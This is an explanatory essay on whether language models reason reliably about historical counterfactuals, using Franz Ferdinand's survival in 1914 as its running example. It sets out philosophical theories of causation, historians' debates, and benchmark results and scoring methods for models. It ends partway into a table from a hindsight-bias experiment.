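# How reliable language models are at counterfactual historical reasoning

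## What a historical what-if question asks, and how an answer can be judged

A historical counterfactual is a claim about what would have followed if some past event or decision had been different. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, traces the practice back to Herodotus, who held that Persia would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had lost the sea battle of Salamis in 480 BC. People now also ask counterfactual questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large collections of text to predict what text comes next. The models answer quickly and fluently, and some people want to use the answers in decisions about AI strategy, where the closest precedents are past technologies and arms races. It is hard to tell whether the answers can be trusted, because there is no record of what would have happened to check them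 against.

Historians have argued for a century about whether a general war would have begun in 1914 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, had survived. Gavrilo Princip shot and killed him in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary then threatened Serbia, Russia came to Serbia's defence, Germany came to Austria-Hungary's, and within weeks most of Europe was at war. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000) describes how easily the assassination could have failed. An accomplice had already tried and failed to kill the archduke and his wife that day, and Princip was lamenting the failure when their car, held up by a wrong turn at the head of the procession, stopped in front of him. The premise of a what-if question is the change to the past that it asks people to assume, which in this case is Franz Ferdinand's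 survival.

### The what-if inside a causal claim

A historian who writes that the assassination caused the war implies that without the assassination the war would not have happened, or would at least have been less likely. Levy points out that nearly all causal statements have an implication of this kind. The exception is a claim of sufficiency, such as "The assassination was enough to start a war", which leaves open what would have happened without the assassination, since something else might also have been enough.

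The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this link in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes it. Lewis ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when some world with both A and C is more like ours than any world with A but not C. In this theory, an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* when *e* would not have occurred without *c*.

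The answer depends heavily on which worlds count as close. Lewis holds the past fixed until just before the change and allows one small "miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature, to bring about the change. After that, events follow the usual laws. In the Sarajevo case, everything up to that morning stays as it was, the procession keeps to its route, and July 1914 unfolds from there. Lewis does not allow backtracking, which means reasoning from the change to what must have been different before it. For example, someone might argue that the archduke could only have survived if Serbian nationalism had been weaker, and that weaker nationalism would have meant peace. They would be answering a different question, because they have replaced the background of the crisis with a calmer one.

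However, an event can cause an outcome that does not depend on it. Suppose two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator, and B holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. A's shot kills the dictator, but he would have died without it. Lewis still counts the shot as a cause because a chain of events runs from A's aim through the bullet in flight to the death, and each event depends on the one before it. The outbreak of the First World War may be a similar case. If another Balkan crisis would have set off a general war that autumn, then the assassination of Franz Ferdinand caused the war that broke out, but a general war would have come without it. So someone can be right about the causes of the war and still be wrong about whether war would have come without the assassination.

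Lewis later revised his definition to allow for chance. Under the revised definition, *e* depends on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. Most historical what-ifs involve chance in this way, so a sensible answer is a probability.

James Woodward, also a philosopher, starts from experiments. On his account, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else, would change Y. The words "nothing else" are needed because X and Y can share a cause. Low barometer readings go with storms, for example, because low air pressure produces both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents this account next to related work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)), the probability after somebody pushes the needle down by hand, equals P(storm).

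Woodward calls the right sort of change an intervention, and gives four conditions for it:

- The intervention alone fixes the value of X.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

Suppose the question is whether a general war would have begun in 1914 if the archduke had lived through the day. The imagined change should affect the outbreak of war only through his survival. A driver who happens to stay on the planned route meets this condition, but a Serbian government that arrests the plotters at the border does not, because the arrest would itself have eased relations between Vienna and Belgrade.

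*Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) makes the same point with an example about breakfast. Whether the author would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen depends on why the oatmeal was missing. The answer is yes if the children had finished it, but no if nobody had gone shopping, because then there would have been no bread either. Virmajoki advises imagining the oatmeal gone in a way that doesn't otherwise affect the meal, whether or not that is the most likely way for it to go missing. Lewis and Woodward disagree about much in the theory of causation, but for Sarajevo the change to imagine is the same under either approach, a car that does not stop in front of Princip.

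### Short-range questions and long alternative histories

The question of whether war would have begun in 1914 covers only six months. For the war's centenary, NPR asked Lebow and the historians Margaret MacMillan and Christopher Clark what the following decades would have looked like without it, in *A World Without World War I, Featuring Health-Nut Hitler* (2014). In their version, the October Revolution fails, and Lenin becomes a professor of Russian history at Columbia University and helps write a pro-union musical. Hitler manages a company that produces alternative medicine. There is no Holocaust, atomic bomb or moon landing, and antibiotics arrive late.

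Much of that is play, but a long story is improbable even when each step is plausible. If a story needs *n* steps and each has an even chance given the ones before, the whole story has probability 0.5ⁿ, which is about 0.03 for five steps and 0.004 for eight. Lebow illustrates this with his own chain, in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and invents a new style, other artists take it up, romanticism and then nationalism lose ground, and Europe escapes both world wars. Each link is arguable, but the whole chain is so improbable that it is close to worthless as a prediction.

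However, the multiplication gives the probability of only one particular story. Several routes may lead to the same outcome, which makes the outcome more likely than any one of them. In a world without the war, "no Nazi government in 1933" could be a reasonable bet even though any detailed account of that world is unlikely to be right.

Longer chains of cause and effect also give outside events more chances to interfere. Levy cites the political scientist James Fearon, who used cellular automata (simple simulations in which each cell of a grid follows fixed local rules) to show how a system can be regular over a few steps and irregular over many. Fearon would restrict counterfactuals to causes and effects that lie close together. But long-term outcomes are not always harder to predict. Levy notes that the overall value of the stock market is easier to predict over the long term than the short.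 The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, whom Lebow discusses, think that a Spanish army landed by the Armada in 1588 would almost certainly have conquered England, but that England would have expelled it fairly soon under Philip II's weaker successor, making the eventual result not so different from what happened.

### The Tetlock and Belkin criteria, applied to 1914

In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. Later writers have mostly kept them, with amendments. The criteria test an argument's reasoning because there is no actual outcome to check it against.

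A what-if question first has to be clear, and the 1914 question is less clear than it seems. Levy observes that it matters whether Princip fired and missed, killed only the archduke's wife Sophie, never fired after the earlier bomb, or never joined a plot. Austria would have had a serious grievance in some of these cases but none in the last. "War" could also mean a war between Austria and Serbia or a general war, starting in the summer of 1914 or within several years. Specifying the date reduces some of the disagreement among scholars. Lebow argues that without the assassination the war would almost certainly not have occurred. He expects that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced the German army to abandon the Schlieffen Plan, its scheme for defeating France before Russia could mobilise, and that Germany would then have become more cautious. Levy replies that German leaders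 would have foreseen this and fought to prevent it, though he and Lebow could both be right about 1914 itself.

Cotenability is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for consistency among the assumptions that link an argument's premise to its outcome. The standard example of failure is the economic historian Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have grown nearly as fast without railroads, partly because the internal combustion engine would have come sooner. Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would have been able to build railroads. Levy's reply to Lebow is partly a similar objection. Lebow himself explains the decision of 1914 partly by German fear of a rising Russia, and it is awkward to keep that fear for 1914 but drop it for 1916, when Russia would have been even stronger.

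Tetlock and Belkin also want the premise to be consistent with the connecting assumptions, but Virmajoki disagrees. If a bacterial culture starts at 1,000 cells and doubles every hour, it cannot hold 8,000 after two hours, because it should hold 4,000. We can still use the doubling rule to work out that 8,000 cells would have become 16,000 an hour later. Virmajoki's objection seems right, and it fits Lewis's idea of a small miracle, which lets us break the rules once to bring about the premise, provided they hold afterwards.

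The 1914 case meets the test of minimal rewriting of history about as well as any case can. Levy judges that the assassination plot was, before it happened, more likely to fail than to succeed. He contrasts this with the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have meant no Cold War, because whatever made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the effect of democracy alone. But even a small change to history may not lead to the proposed outcome. Lebow imagines Richard Nixon winning the very close election of 1960 and, being more hawkish than Kennedy, bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But Nixon's hawkishness might well have led him to send American forces into the failing Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, and if they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no Soviet missiles in Cuba.

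The case is weaker on fit with theory. International relations has few well-established laws, as Levy concedes, so scholars have to rely on contested generalisations. The prospects for peace after 1914 look poor if states facing a rising rival tend to start preventive wars, but better if great wars need a catalyst as well as underlying tension. Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki does not, and proposes mapping the range of histories that each theory allows. This accurately reflects the state of the theories, but it is of little use to someone who needs a single probability.

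The standard that a counterfactual should fit statistical generalisations is easier to meet than one might expect for a single event such as the shooting in Sarajevo. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, whose work Levy cites, compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones, reasoning that success or failure is largely luck. Success affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change. This result is highly relevant to Sarajevo, but it is an average over many attempts in many countries, none of which faced the alliances and war plans of 1914. Levy does not require statistical support, because no statistic could settle whether Al Gore, as president, would have invaded Iraq in 2003. He contrasts this with American football, where analysts can state each side's probability of winning at every point in the game.

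The remaining criterion, projectability, is that the general principle behind an answer should make correct predictions about new cases. If fear of a rising rival would have driven Germany to war by 1917, the same fear ought to have driven other states to war elsewhere, and a researcher can check whether it did. Virmajoki warns that a failed prediction doesn't necessarily refute the principle, because a side assumption may be wrong instead. Even so, this is probably the most useful of the six criteria for judging a language model, because it tests the principle on real cases with known results.

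The criteria support a fairly good argument that, if the archduke had survived, no general war would have begun in the summer of 1914, but they do not establish what would have happened over the next three years.

### The historians' dispute

Many historians think counterfactual history is a waste of time. E. H. Carr, the British historian of Soviet Russia, dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games. In Levy's summary, Carr argued that writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, make up what follows, and tend to reach conclusions that suit their own politics.

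The historian Richard Evans (2014) makes a sharper argument in *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives! A World Without World War I*, a review of Lebow's book of that name. He objects that writers of counterfactuals appeal to chance to change one event, then forget about chance and treat a whole series of consequences as if they were necessary. Lebow derives many contradictory futures from the archduke's survival, which Evans takes as a sign that the method is arbitrary. Although one man's fate may be luck, the conflict between Austria and Serbia was not, and it had already brought Austria and Russia to the brink of war in the winter of 1912–13.

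Niall Ferguson's best argument against Carr is that the men who made the decisions of July 1914 did not know what would happen. They weighed several possible futures, and a historian who ignores the ones that did not happen cannot explain their choices. Ferguson therefore sets a strict rule that historians should consider only alternatives that contemporaries demonstrably considered and recorded. This partly answers Carr, but Lebow points out that the rule excludes every alternative that depends on an accident, including one in which the procession in Sarajevo keeps to its route.

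The Cambridge sociologist Geoffrey Hawthorn argued in *Plausible Worlds* (1991) that the force of an explanation depends on the alternative it implies. Historians who explain anything therefore already rely on counterfactuals, and should choose ones that were possible. One of his examples is whether prompt public health measures could have saved many lives in fourteenth-century Europe during the Black Death. Lebow answers that townspeople would have had to believe that human action could affect the spread of disease, and towns would have needed the authority to restrict travel and trade over the objections of the rich. Neither condition was realistic at the time.

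Evans is right about the long alternative histories. Levy, who defends the method, makes the same complaint about colleagues who argue that the world is contingent and then state with near certainty what a change would have led to. The objection is much weaker against a short-range answer with a probability attached. The sceptics also use counterfactuals themselves. Carr treated Stalin as having hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which, as Lebow notes, implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. Evans makes the plausible claim in his review that the Austro-Serbian conflict would have continued, and quite possibly deepened, even if the archduke had survived.

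### Scores, and the missing answer key

Working out the consequences of a changed past is, in Levy's view, the same problem as forecasting. Forecasters have one great advantage, which is that the outcome eventually arrives and somebody can score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

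Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. Overconfidence worsens the score on average. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5.

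A single score is weak evidence of skill, so researchers average over many questions. They also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% should occur. Calibration is only part of skill, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if 30% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster can achieve perfect calibration by giving every event a 30% chance.

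Suppose a language model gives a 0.7 chance that a general war would have started in 1914 if the archduke had lived. The squared error of that forecast is 0.09 if the war would have started and 0.49 if it would not, but nobody can ever know which score is correct.

A language model's training text stops at a date called its training cutoff. For a model with a 2026 cutoff, that text can cover the whole twentieth century and include many books explaining why the First World War was inevitable. Human historians have read the same books and are prone to hindsight bias, which is judging an outcome to have been more predictable than it was because one knows it happened. For both, it is difficult to separate reasoning about 1914 from knowledge of what followed.

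Lacking an answer key, researchers test something close to the what-if question and argue from the result. They have used these substitutes:

- Reasoning tests are problems with an altered premise, some of them with a correct answer that follows from stated rules.
- In bias experiments, researchers vary what they tell a model about an outcome, or how they word a question, and see whether its judgement shifts when it should not.
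- Comparisons with measured policy effects rely on natural experiments, past events that changed conditions for some people and not for comparable others, so that researchers can check a model's prediction against an estimate of what the change did.
- In a backtest, a model forecasts, as if from an earlier date, events whose outcomes are already known, and the main worry is leakage, outcome information that reaches the model and improves its score illegitimately.
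- Forecasts of events that are still in the future remove that worry, though researchers have to wait for the results.
- Vintage models, trained only on text written before a chosen historical date, allow a test on old events that the model has never read about.
- Historians' own tests set a model's account of the past against the sources and against professional judgement.

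## Tests of counterfactual reasoning, from formal puzzles to open questions

Some what-if questions have a correct answer because they include every rule needed to work it out. Researchers have tested language models on thousands of these puzzles, which test the reasoning used in historical counterfactuals but require no knowledge of history. A model that fails them is unlikely to be reliable on a historical question, such as one about Austria in 1914, though even one that solves them may get that question wrong.

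### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

- Abduction: reason back from what happened to the background conditions that must have held.
- Action: set the variable in question to its new value, whatever its usual causes would have made it.
- Prediction: keep the background conditions and recompute everything that depends on the changed variable.

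Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, give the example of a student who had no tutoring, studied for five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. What would she have scored with tutoring? Suppose that two rules hold for students like her, with tutoring equal to 1 if a student has it and 0 if not:

hours = 4 + 4 × tutoring + *u*

score = 70 + hours + 3 × tutoring + *v*

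Here *u* and *v* stand for whatever else affects this student, such as diligence or a good memory. Abduction infers their values from the facts. She studied for five hours without tutoring, so *u* = 1, and she scored 78, so *v* = 3. Action sets tutoring to 1. Prediction then gives 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 hours of study and a score of 70 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 85, which matches the figures in the original example.

It is easy to skip abduction and apply the rules with *u* and *v* at zero, which gives eight hours and a score of 81. That is the right answer for a typical student with tutoring, but this student's actual results show that she does better than the typical one.

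A historian asking about 1914 goes through the same steps without the equations. The historian uses the real July crisis as evidence of how far German leaders were willing to go, assumes they would have been just as willing if the archduke's car had kept to its route, and then works out what would have followed.

### Formal puzzles with invented words

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions that call for these steps. In the simplest kind, the model reads that X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on down to Y, and must decide whether Y would occur without X. The questions use made-up words such as "Kelp" and "Ziklo" instead of letters, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real things. Each question involves five to nine events. The correct answer is "yes" half the time, so guessing scores about 50%.

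The questions come in five types. A basic question changes one event, and a joint question changes two together. A nested question makes one assumption, then a second within the resulting world. A conditional question adds an observation about what happened. A backdoor question includes a common cause of the changed event and the outcome, such as the air pressure that affects both the barometer reading and the storm.

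Models from 2024 did badly. The best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68.0%, while GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five question types. Two doctoral students who knew causal inference spent four hours on a sample of 200 questions and scored 97.75%.

Chen and colleagues first asked the questions without advice on method, which caused much of the failure. An existing prompt, CausalCoT, which has the model write out the causal graph and classify the question before answering, raised GPT-4o's score to 75.8%. Chen and colleagues then wrote their own prompt, CoIn, which lays out Pearl's three steps with worked examples and adds a final check. With it, GPT-4o reached 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 91.8%. So these models could mostly carry out the steps, but usually only when a prompt laid them out.

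Newer models do much better. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six on the CounterBench questions, with scores ranging from 77% for Qwen3-Max to 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The finding that language models answer such questions at chance is out of date, although the doctoral students still score much higher.

### The step at which models fail

Chen and colleagues sorted the errors that models made with CausalCoT and found that 86% were in the inference step, where the model had the causal relations right but worked out the wrong consequences.

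Yang and colleagues found much the same on very different material. They collected 11 existing datasets covering text, images, arithmetic and computer code, and divided the reasoning into four tasks: picking out the variables, drawing the causal graph that connects them, identifying what the question changes, and working out the result. For each task they gave the model the correct results of the earlier ones, so that early mistakes could not affect later tasks.

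Most tasks were scored by F1, which combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The five models mostly scored above 90% on drawing the graph and were generally good at identifying the change. They were weaker at working out the result, even when given the correct graph. GPT-4o, the best of the five, scored 80% on CRASS, a set of short everyday what-if questions, but only 56% on a set about writing code. Every model also did better on the intermediate variable (the hours of study, in the tutoring example) than on the final outcome, which suggests that errors build up along the chain.

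Yang and colleagues' answer key is more open to dispute than CounterBench's, because everyday scenarios allow more than one reasonable reading. In one example, a runner collapses during a marathon. The expected intermediate cause is dehydration, and they count it as overthinking when a model that explored several lines of reasoning proposed overexertion or a lack of training. Many people would accept either of those answers, so some of the measured weakness on everyday questions may be reasonable disagreement with the key.

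Formal puzzles also leave out much of what makes counterfactual history difficult. In CounterBench, the listed causes are the only ones, so if X is the only listed cause of V1, V1 cannot happen without X. In 1914, however, another Balkan crisis might have started the war without the assassination, and there is no list of rules from which to calculate how likely that was.

Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) have a similar worry about CRASS in their survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*. They report that advanced models already do very well on it, but each CRASS question changes one thing in a simple scene, whereas real cases involve long contexts, several interacting events and unobserved factors. They also describe a sharp drop in performance from short causal judgements to long texts in which several causes contribute to different degrees. Most historical explanation is more like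 the long texts.

### Premises that contradict what a model knows

Tests with invented words keep a model from relying on its knowledge of the world, but historical questions require that knowledge. A counterfactual about 1914, for example, requires a model to use what it knows about Europe that year while setting aside the best-known fact about that summer. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses a simpler case: "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France and keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

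In their main experiment they told a model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about causes. They varied how the assumption related to common knowledge:

- It agreed with common knowledge. Told that heavy rain causes flooding, does rain cause damage to infrastructure? GPT-4o and GPT-5 got between 90% and 100% right.
- It added something new. Told that rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, does rain improve Timmy's health? Accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%.
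- It contradicted common knowledge. Told that rain makes deserts expand, does rain promote the growth of cacti? Accuracy was close to 50%, the same as guessing.
- It was irrelevant. Told that fatty food causes heart attacks, does rain cause flooding? The models did well, and GPT-5 was almost perfect.

Training GPT-4o further on 160 examples of counterfactual reasoning raised it to about 90% on new information but barely helped with contradictions.

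GPT-5's failure to beat chance is surprising, and unclear questions may partly explain it. Yamin and colleagues told the models to assume the stated link and to "feel free to extrapolate", but did not make clear which other facts about rain still held. A careful person who heard that rain spreads deserts might reasonably hesitate over the cacti. Newer models do well on clearer questions. Wang and colleagues also tested their six models on IfQA, a set of short questions with counterfactual premises and agreed answers, like the one about the Eiffel Tower. All six gave the expected answer about 90% of the time or more.

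Companies train their models to stick to facts, and Yamin and colleagues suspected that this makes the models less likely to accept a false premise. To remove that influence, they trained small models from scratch on invented facts and then on counterfactual questions. These models instead learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise, and they never did well when the premise was irrelevant to the question. When training included counterfactual questions from the start, accuracy approached 100%. The difficulty therefore does not seem to be built into this kind of model, which can fail either by ignoring a premise or by relying on it too much.

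Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested pure logic, where the right answer is clearer. Their CounterLogic dataset has 1,800 arguments in nine logical forms. Half are valid, and half have believable conclusions. For example, "All cats are dogs, so some cats are dogs" is valid, although nobody believes the conclusion. The researchers told the models to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

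Eleven models were tested on CounterLogic and five other datasets. On valid arguments, the models were right 72% of the time when the conclusion fitted the knowledge from their training and 58% when it did not. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

The gap varied widely around this average. It was about 4 points on CounterLogic's own items and 27 on a set of syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). For four of the six datasets, Joishy and colleagues had to ask the language models which conclusions were believable, so those figures are less certain. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a gap of one point or less on the syllogisms. This is encouraging because most newer models reason this way, but both models still had gaps of about 15 points on FOLIO, a dataset of longer narrative puzzles.

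Negation widened the gap, but longer chains of reasoning did not. The gap was more than 30 points for arguments of the form "either p or q; not p; therefore q". Historical premises are often negations, such as "Princip did not fire", so the same effect could appear in historical reasoning, though an exercise about cats is weak evidence for this.

Joishy and colleagues also cut the gap from 14 points to 7 by first asking the model whether the conclusion was factually correct and then asking, in a second message, whether it followed from the premises. Overall accuracy rose by 4 points. The benefit disappeared when they put both requests into a single message. Someone with a historical question could similarly ask the model what really happened before stating the premise. This takes little effort, but Joishy and colleagues did not test it on history, and their method helped only modestly on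 FOLIO.

Premise drift occurs when a model accepts a counterfactual premise at first but reverts to actual history later in a long answer. For example, a model might agree that Franz Ferdinand survived Sarajevo, then describe his nephew Karl inheriting the throne in 1916. Karl did inherit it that year, but only because his uncle was dead. A question with a one-word answer leaves little room for this kind of mistake.

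### How WhatIfBench scores an open answer

Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench to test longer answers. They collected 611 questions that people had already asked on sites including the AlternateHistory forum, Quora and the *What If* pages of the comic xkcd. They kept 220, rewriting some for clarity. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 mix the two. Most of the historical questions are about states, regimes, wars and geopolitics. Because the questions have no agreed answer, Wang and colleagues score the explanation.

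They do this in two ways, both with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the first score, GPT-5.4 breaks an answer into short claims and draws arrows between them to make a causal graph. Each arrow has a label. Only arrows that stand for a cause, condition, result or consequence count, while those for contrast, background or the order of events do not. GPT-5.4 then goes through the counted arrows one at a time and marks each 1 if the answer clearly states that link, in that direction, and 0 if it does not. The Process Metric (PM) is the average:

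PM = supported causal links ÷ all causal links in the graph

Suppose an answer about 1914 reads: "With the archduke alive, Austria has no pretext to attack Serbia, so Russia has no reason to mobilise." The graph has three claims and two arrows, and the text supports both arrows, so the score is 1. If the answer adds that Germany becomes more cautious by 1917, and the graph links this to the claim about Russia with a third arrow that the text doesn't support, the score falls to 2/3.

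The second score uses a rubric, a list of requirements written for each question. They cover things such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms, following the consequences and admitting uncertainty. GPT-5.4 gives each of the *n* requirements a mark *s* from 1 to 10, and the Rubric Metric (RM) is the total as a share of the maximum:

RM = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ 10*n*

Wang and colleagues work through one historical example, in which they ask a model what would have happened if the United States had used women as combat pilots in the Second World War. The model predicted a modest military benefit, no change in who won, and a much larger effect on women's position after the war. Its answer received marks of 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5, for an RM of 25/50, or 0.50. It got the 3 because it never explained what earlier change would have led the American military to accept women in combat.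 Historians would make the same complaint, since the consequences depend partly on how the premise came about.

A model's final score is the average of its PM and RM over all the questions, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62.

| Model | PM, science | PM, history and society | RM, science | RM, history and society | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
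| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.4 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 52.0 |

All six models scored lower on history and society than on science, and most of the difference is in the PM. Wang and colleagues suggest that science has stable laws to reason from, while social questions involve institutions and many people reacting to one another. That is plausible, but for GPT-5.5 the difference in PM also depended on the prompt. With the CausalCoT prompt, its PM on history and society rose from 57 to 68, while its PM on science fell to 64. With CoIn, the first rose to 70 and the second fell to 69. GPT-5.5 therefore did slightly better on history and society than on science by this measure with either prompt.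 Its original score may have been lower partly because it leaves historical links unstated unless someone asks for them.

### The common faults

Wang and colleagues also classified the errors in weak answers, those with a combined score below 60, under five labels. One answer could have several labels. A causal gap is an unsupported link or a missing step between two claims. A broken chain, which they call topology fragmentation, is a longer line of consequences that becomes disconnected. The other three labels are missing mechanisms, failure to meet the rubric, and premise drift. The figures are percentages of each model's weak answers.

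| Model | Causal gap | Broken chain | Missing mechanism | Fails rubric | Premise drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.3 | 42.0 | 18.8 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.6 | 41.3 | 34.9 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.9 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.3 | 37.0 | 29.7 | 41.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.9 | 55.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 38.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.5 | 48.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

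Causal gaps were the most common fault for every model. This fits the results on formal puzzles, where models usually understood the set-up but got the consequences wrong. Premise drift was less common, appearing in more than a third of the weak answers from four of the models and in about one in seven of GPT-5.5's. A reader who knows the period can often spot drift because it brings back a familiar event that should no longer happen. A causal gap is harder to notice in fluent prose, since the claims on either side of it may both sound reasonable.

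### What a high score on WhatIfBench means

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the PM checks an answer's internal structure, not whether its causal links are true. GPT-5.4 is instructed to give credit only for what the answer states, not for historical knowledge. An answer that claimed "because the archduke lived, Britain sold Ireland to France" would pass, since the link and its direction are clear. Checking whether a link is true requires evidence from outside the answer, such as the measured effect of a real policy.

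The RM does more, because the instructions lower the mark for serious factual errors and overconfident speculation. But they reserve the highest marks for answers with several long-range consequences, which deserve the least confidence in a historical counterfactual. A cautious historian might write that a general war in 1914 would have been unlikely and that nobody can know much about 1920. That could be the best available answer, but it would probably get a mediocre mark. Length alone does not seem to matter much. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers, its final score changed by less than one point.

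Human judges mostly agreed with the automatic scores. The correlation between the final scores and human scores was 0.83, compared with 0.94 between one human and another. Agreement was weakest on how the RM ranks answers (0.73, against 0.89 between humans). People who checked the graphs found about nine in ten arrows valid. These checks show that GPT-5.4 applies the scoring rules much as people do, but not that a high-scoring answer is correct about history.

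GPT-5.4 was the judge and GPT-5.5 won, so the scoring may have been biased. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated it with Claude Sonnet 5, made by a different company. The ranking of the six models was identical, and no model's score moved by more than 1.6 points. Claude did not favour its own family either, scoring GPT-5.5 at 65.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 58.9. This is good evidence against favouritism, but weaker evidence against biases that all language models might share, such as a preference for tidy explanations.

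Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the best current model would probably score higher than 64.62. The six models' ranking on WhatIfBench closely matches their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability (rank correlation 0.94). Four small models scored between 41 and 44, well below all six. Scores on this test seem to rise as models improve in general, but the test was not designed to show whether models also become more accurate about unobserved history.

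### Social questions with an answer key

Two other benchmarks deal with social events and still have correct answers to score against. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) takes its questions from a story game in which the player's choices lead to different outcomes. The game contains the other branch, so researchers can check claims about what would have happened against it. The video-capable models they tested did fairly well at basic social understanding but struggled with counterfactual questions. Plausible but wrong cues misled them when the answer depended on what happened in a particular branch. These questions closely resemble historical what-ifs, with the large difference that a scriptwriter decided what would follow from each choice. The benchmark also uses only one game.

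In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) used real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran and the American ruling on TikTok. They changed the names, moved all the dates by up to 180 days, and asked models to predict what came next from a given point. They call the result a "counterfactual social world", but only the names and dates differ from reality, so this is a backtest. It is relevant to historical counterfactuals because a model that cannot predict how a real crisis develops is unlikely to do better with an imaginary one.

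GPT-5.5 came first here too, with 75.0 out of 100, where simple guessing scores about 50. Half of the score is for predicting dates and half is for probabilities, which are scored by their average distance from the outcome. This way of scoring probabilities rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.3. The Brier score would favour the forecast of 0.7. When SocietyBench rescored the answers with a version of the Brier score, GPT-5.5's result on probabilities fell from 75.3 to 70.8, and the order of the models stayed the same.

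The models made two kinds of error that matter for historical reasoning. They were much better at rejecting events that did not happen than at recognising ones that did, with average scores of 76 and 60, although GPT-5.5 did almost equally well on both. They also overestimated the chance that whatever was in the news would continue in the near term. The same tendency could lead a model answering a historical counterfactual to predict the events that actually happened, even when the premise has removed their cause.

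## Experiments on hindsight, narrative and framing

Someone can follow the logic of a what-if question correctly and still be swayed by knowing how events turned out, by a vivid story or by the wording of the question. Psychologists have measured these effects in people. Their results are a useful baseline for language models because the models learned from text written by people with these biases.

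### Hindsight in people

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One account described Britain's war against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814, up to a point where the British had suffered several small defeats. One group read only the account. The other four groups also read a final sentence naming one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of them read something false. These are the average probabilities they gave, in percent:

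| Ending the group read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate, peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
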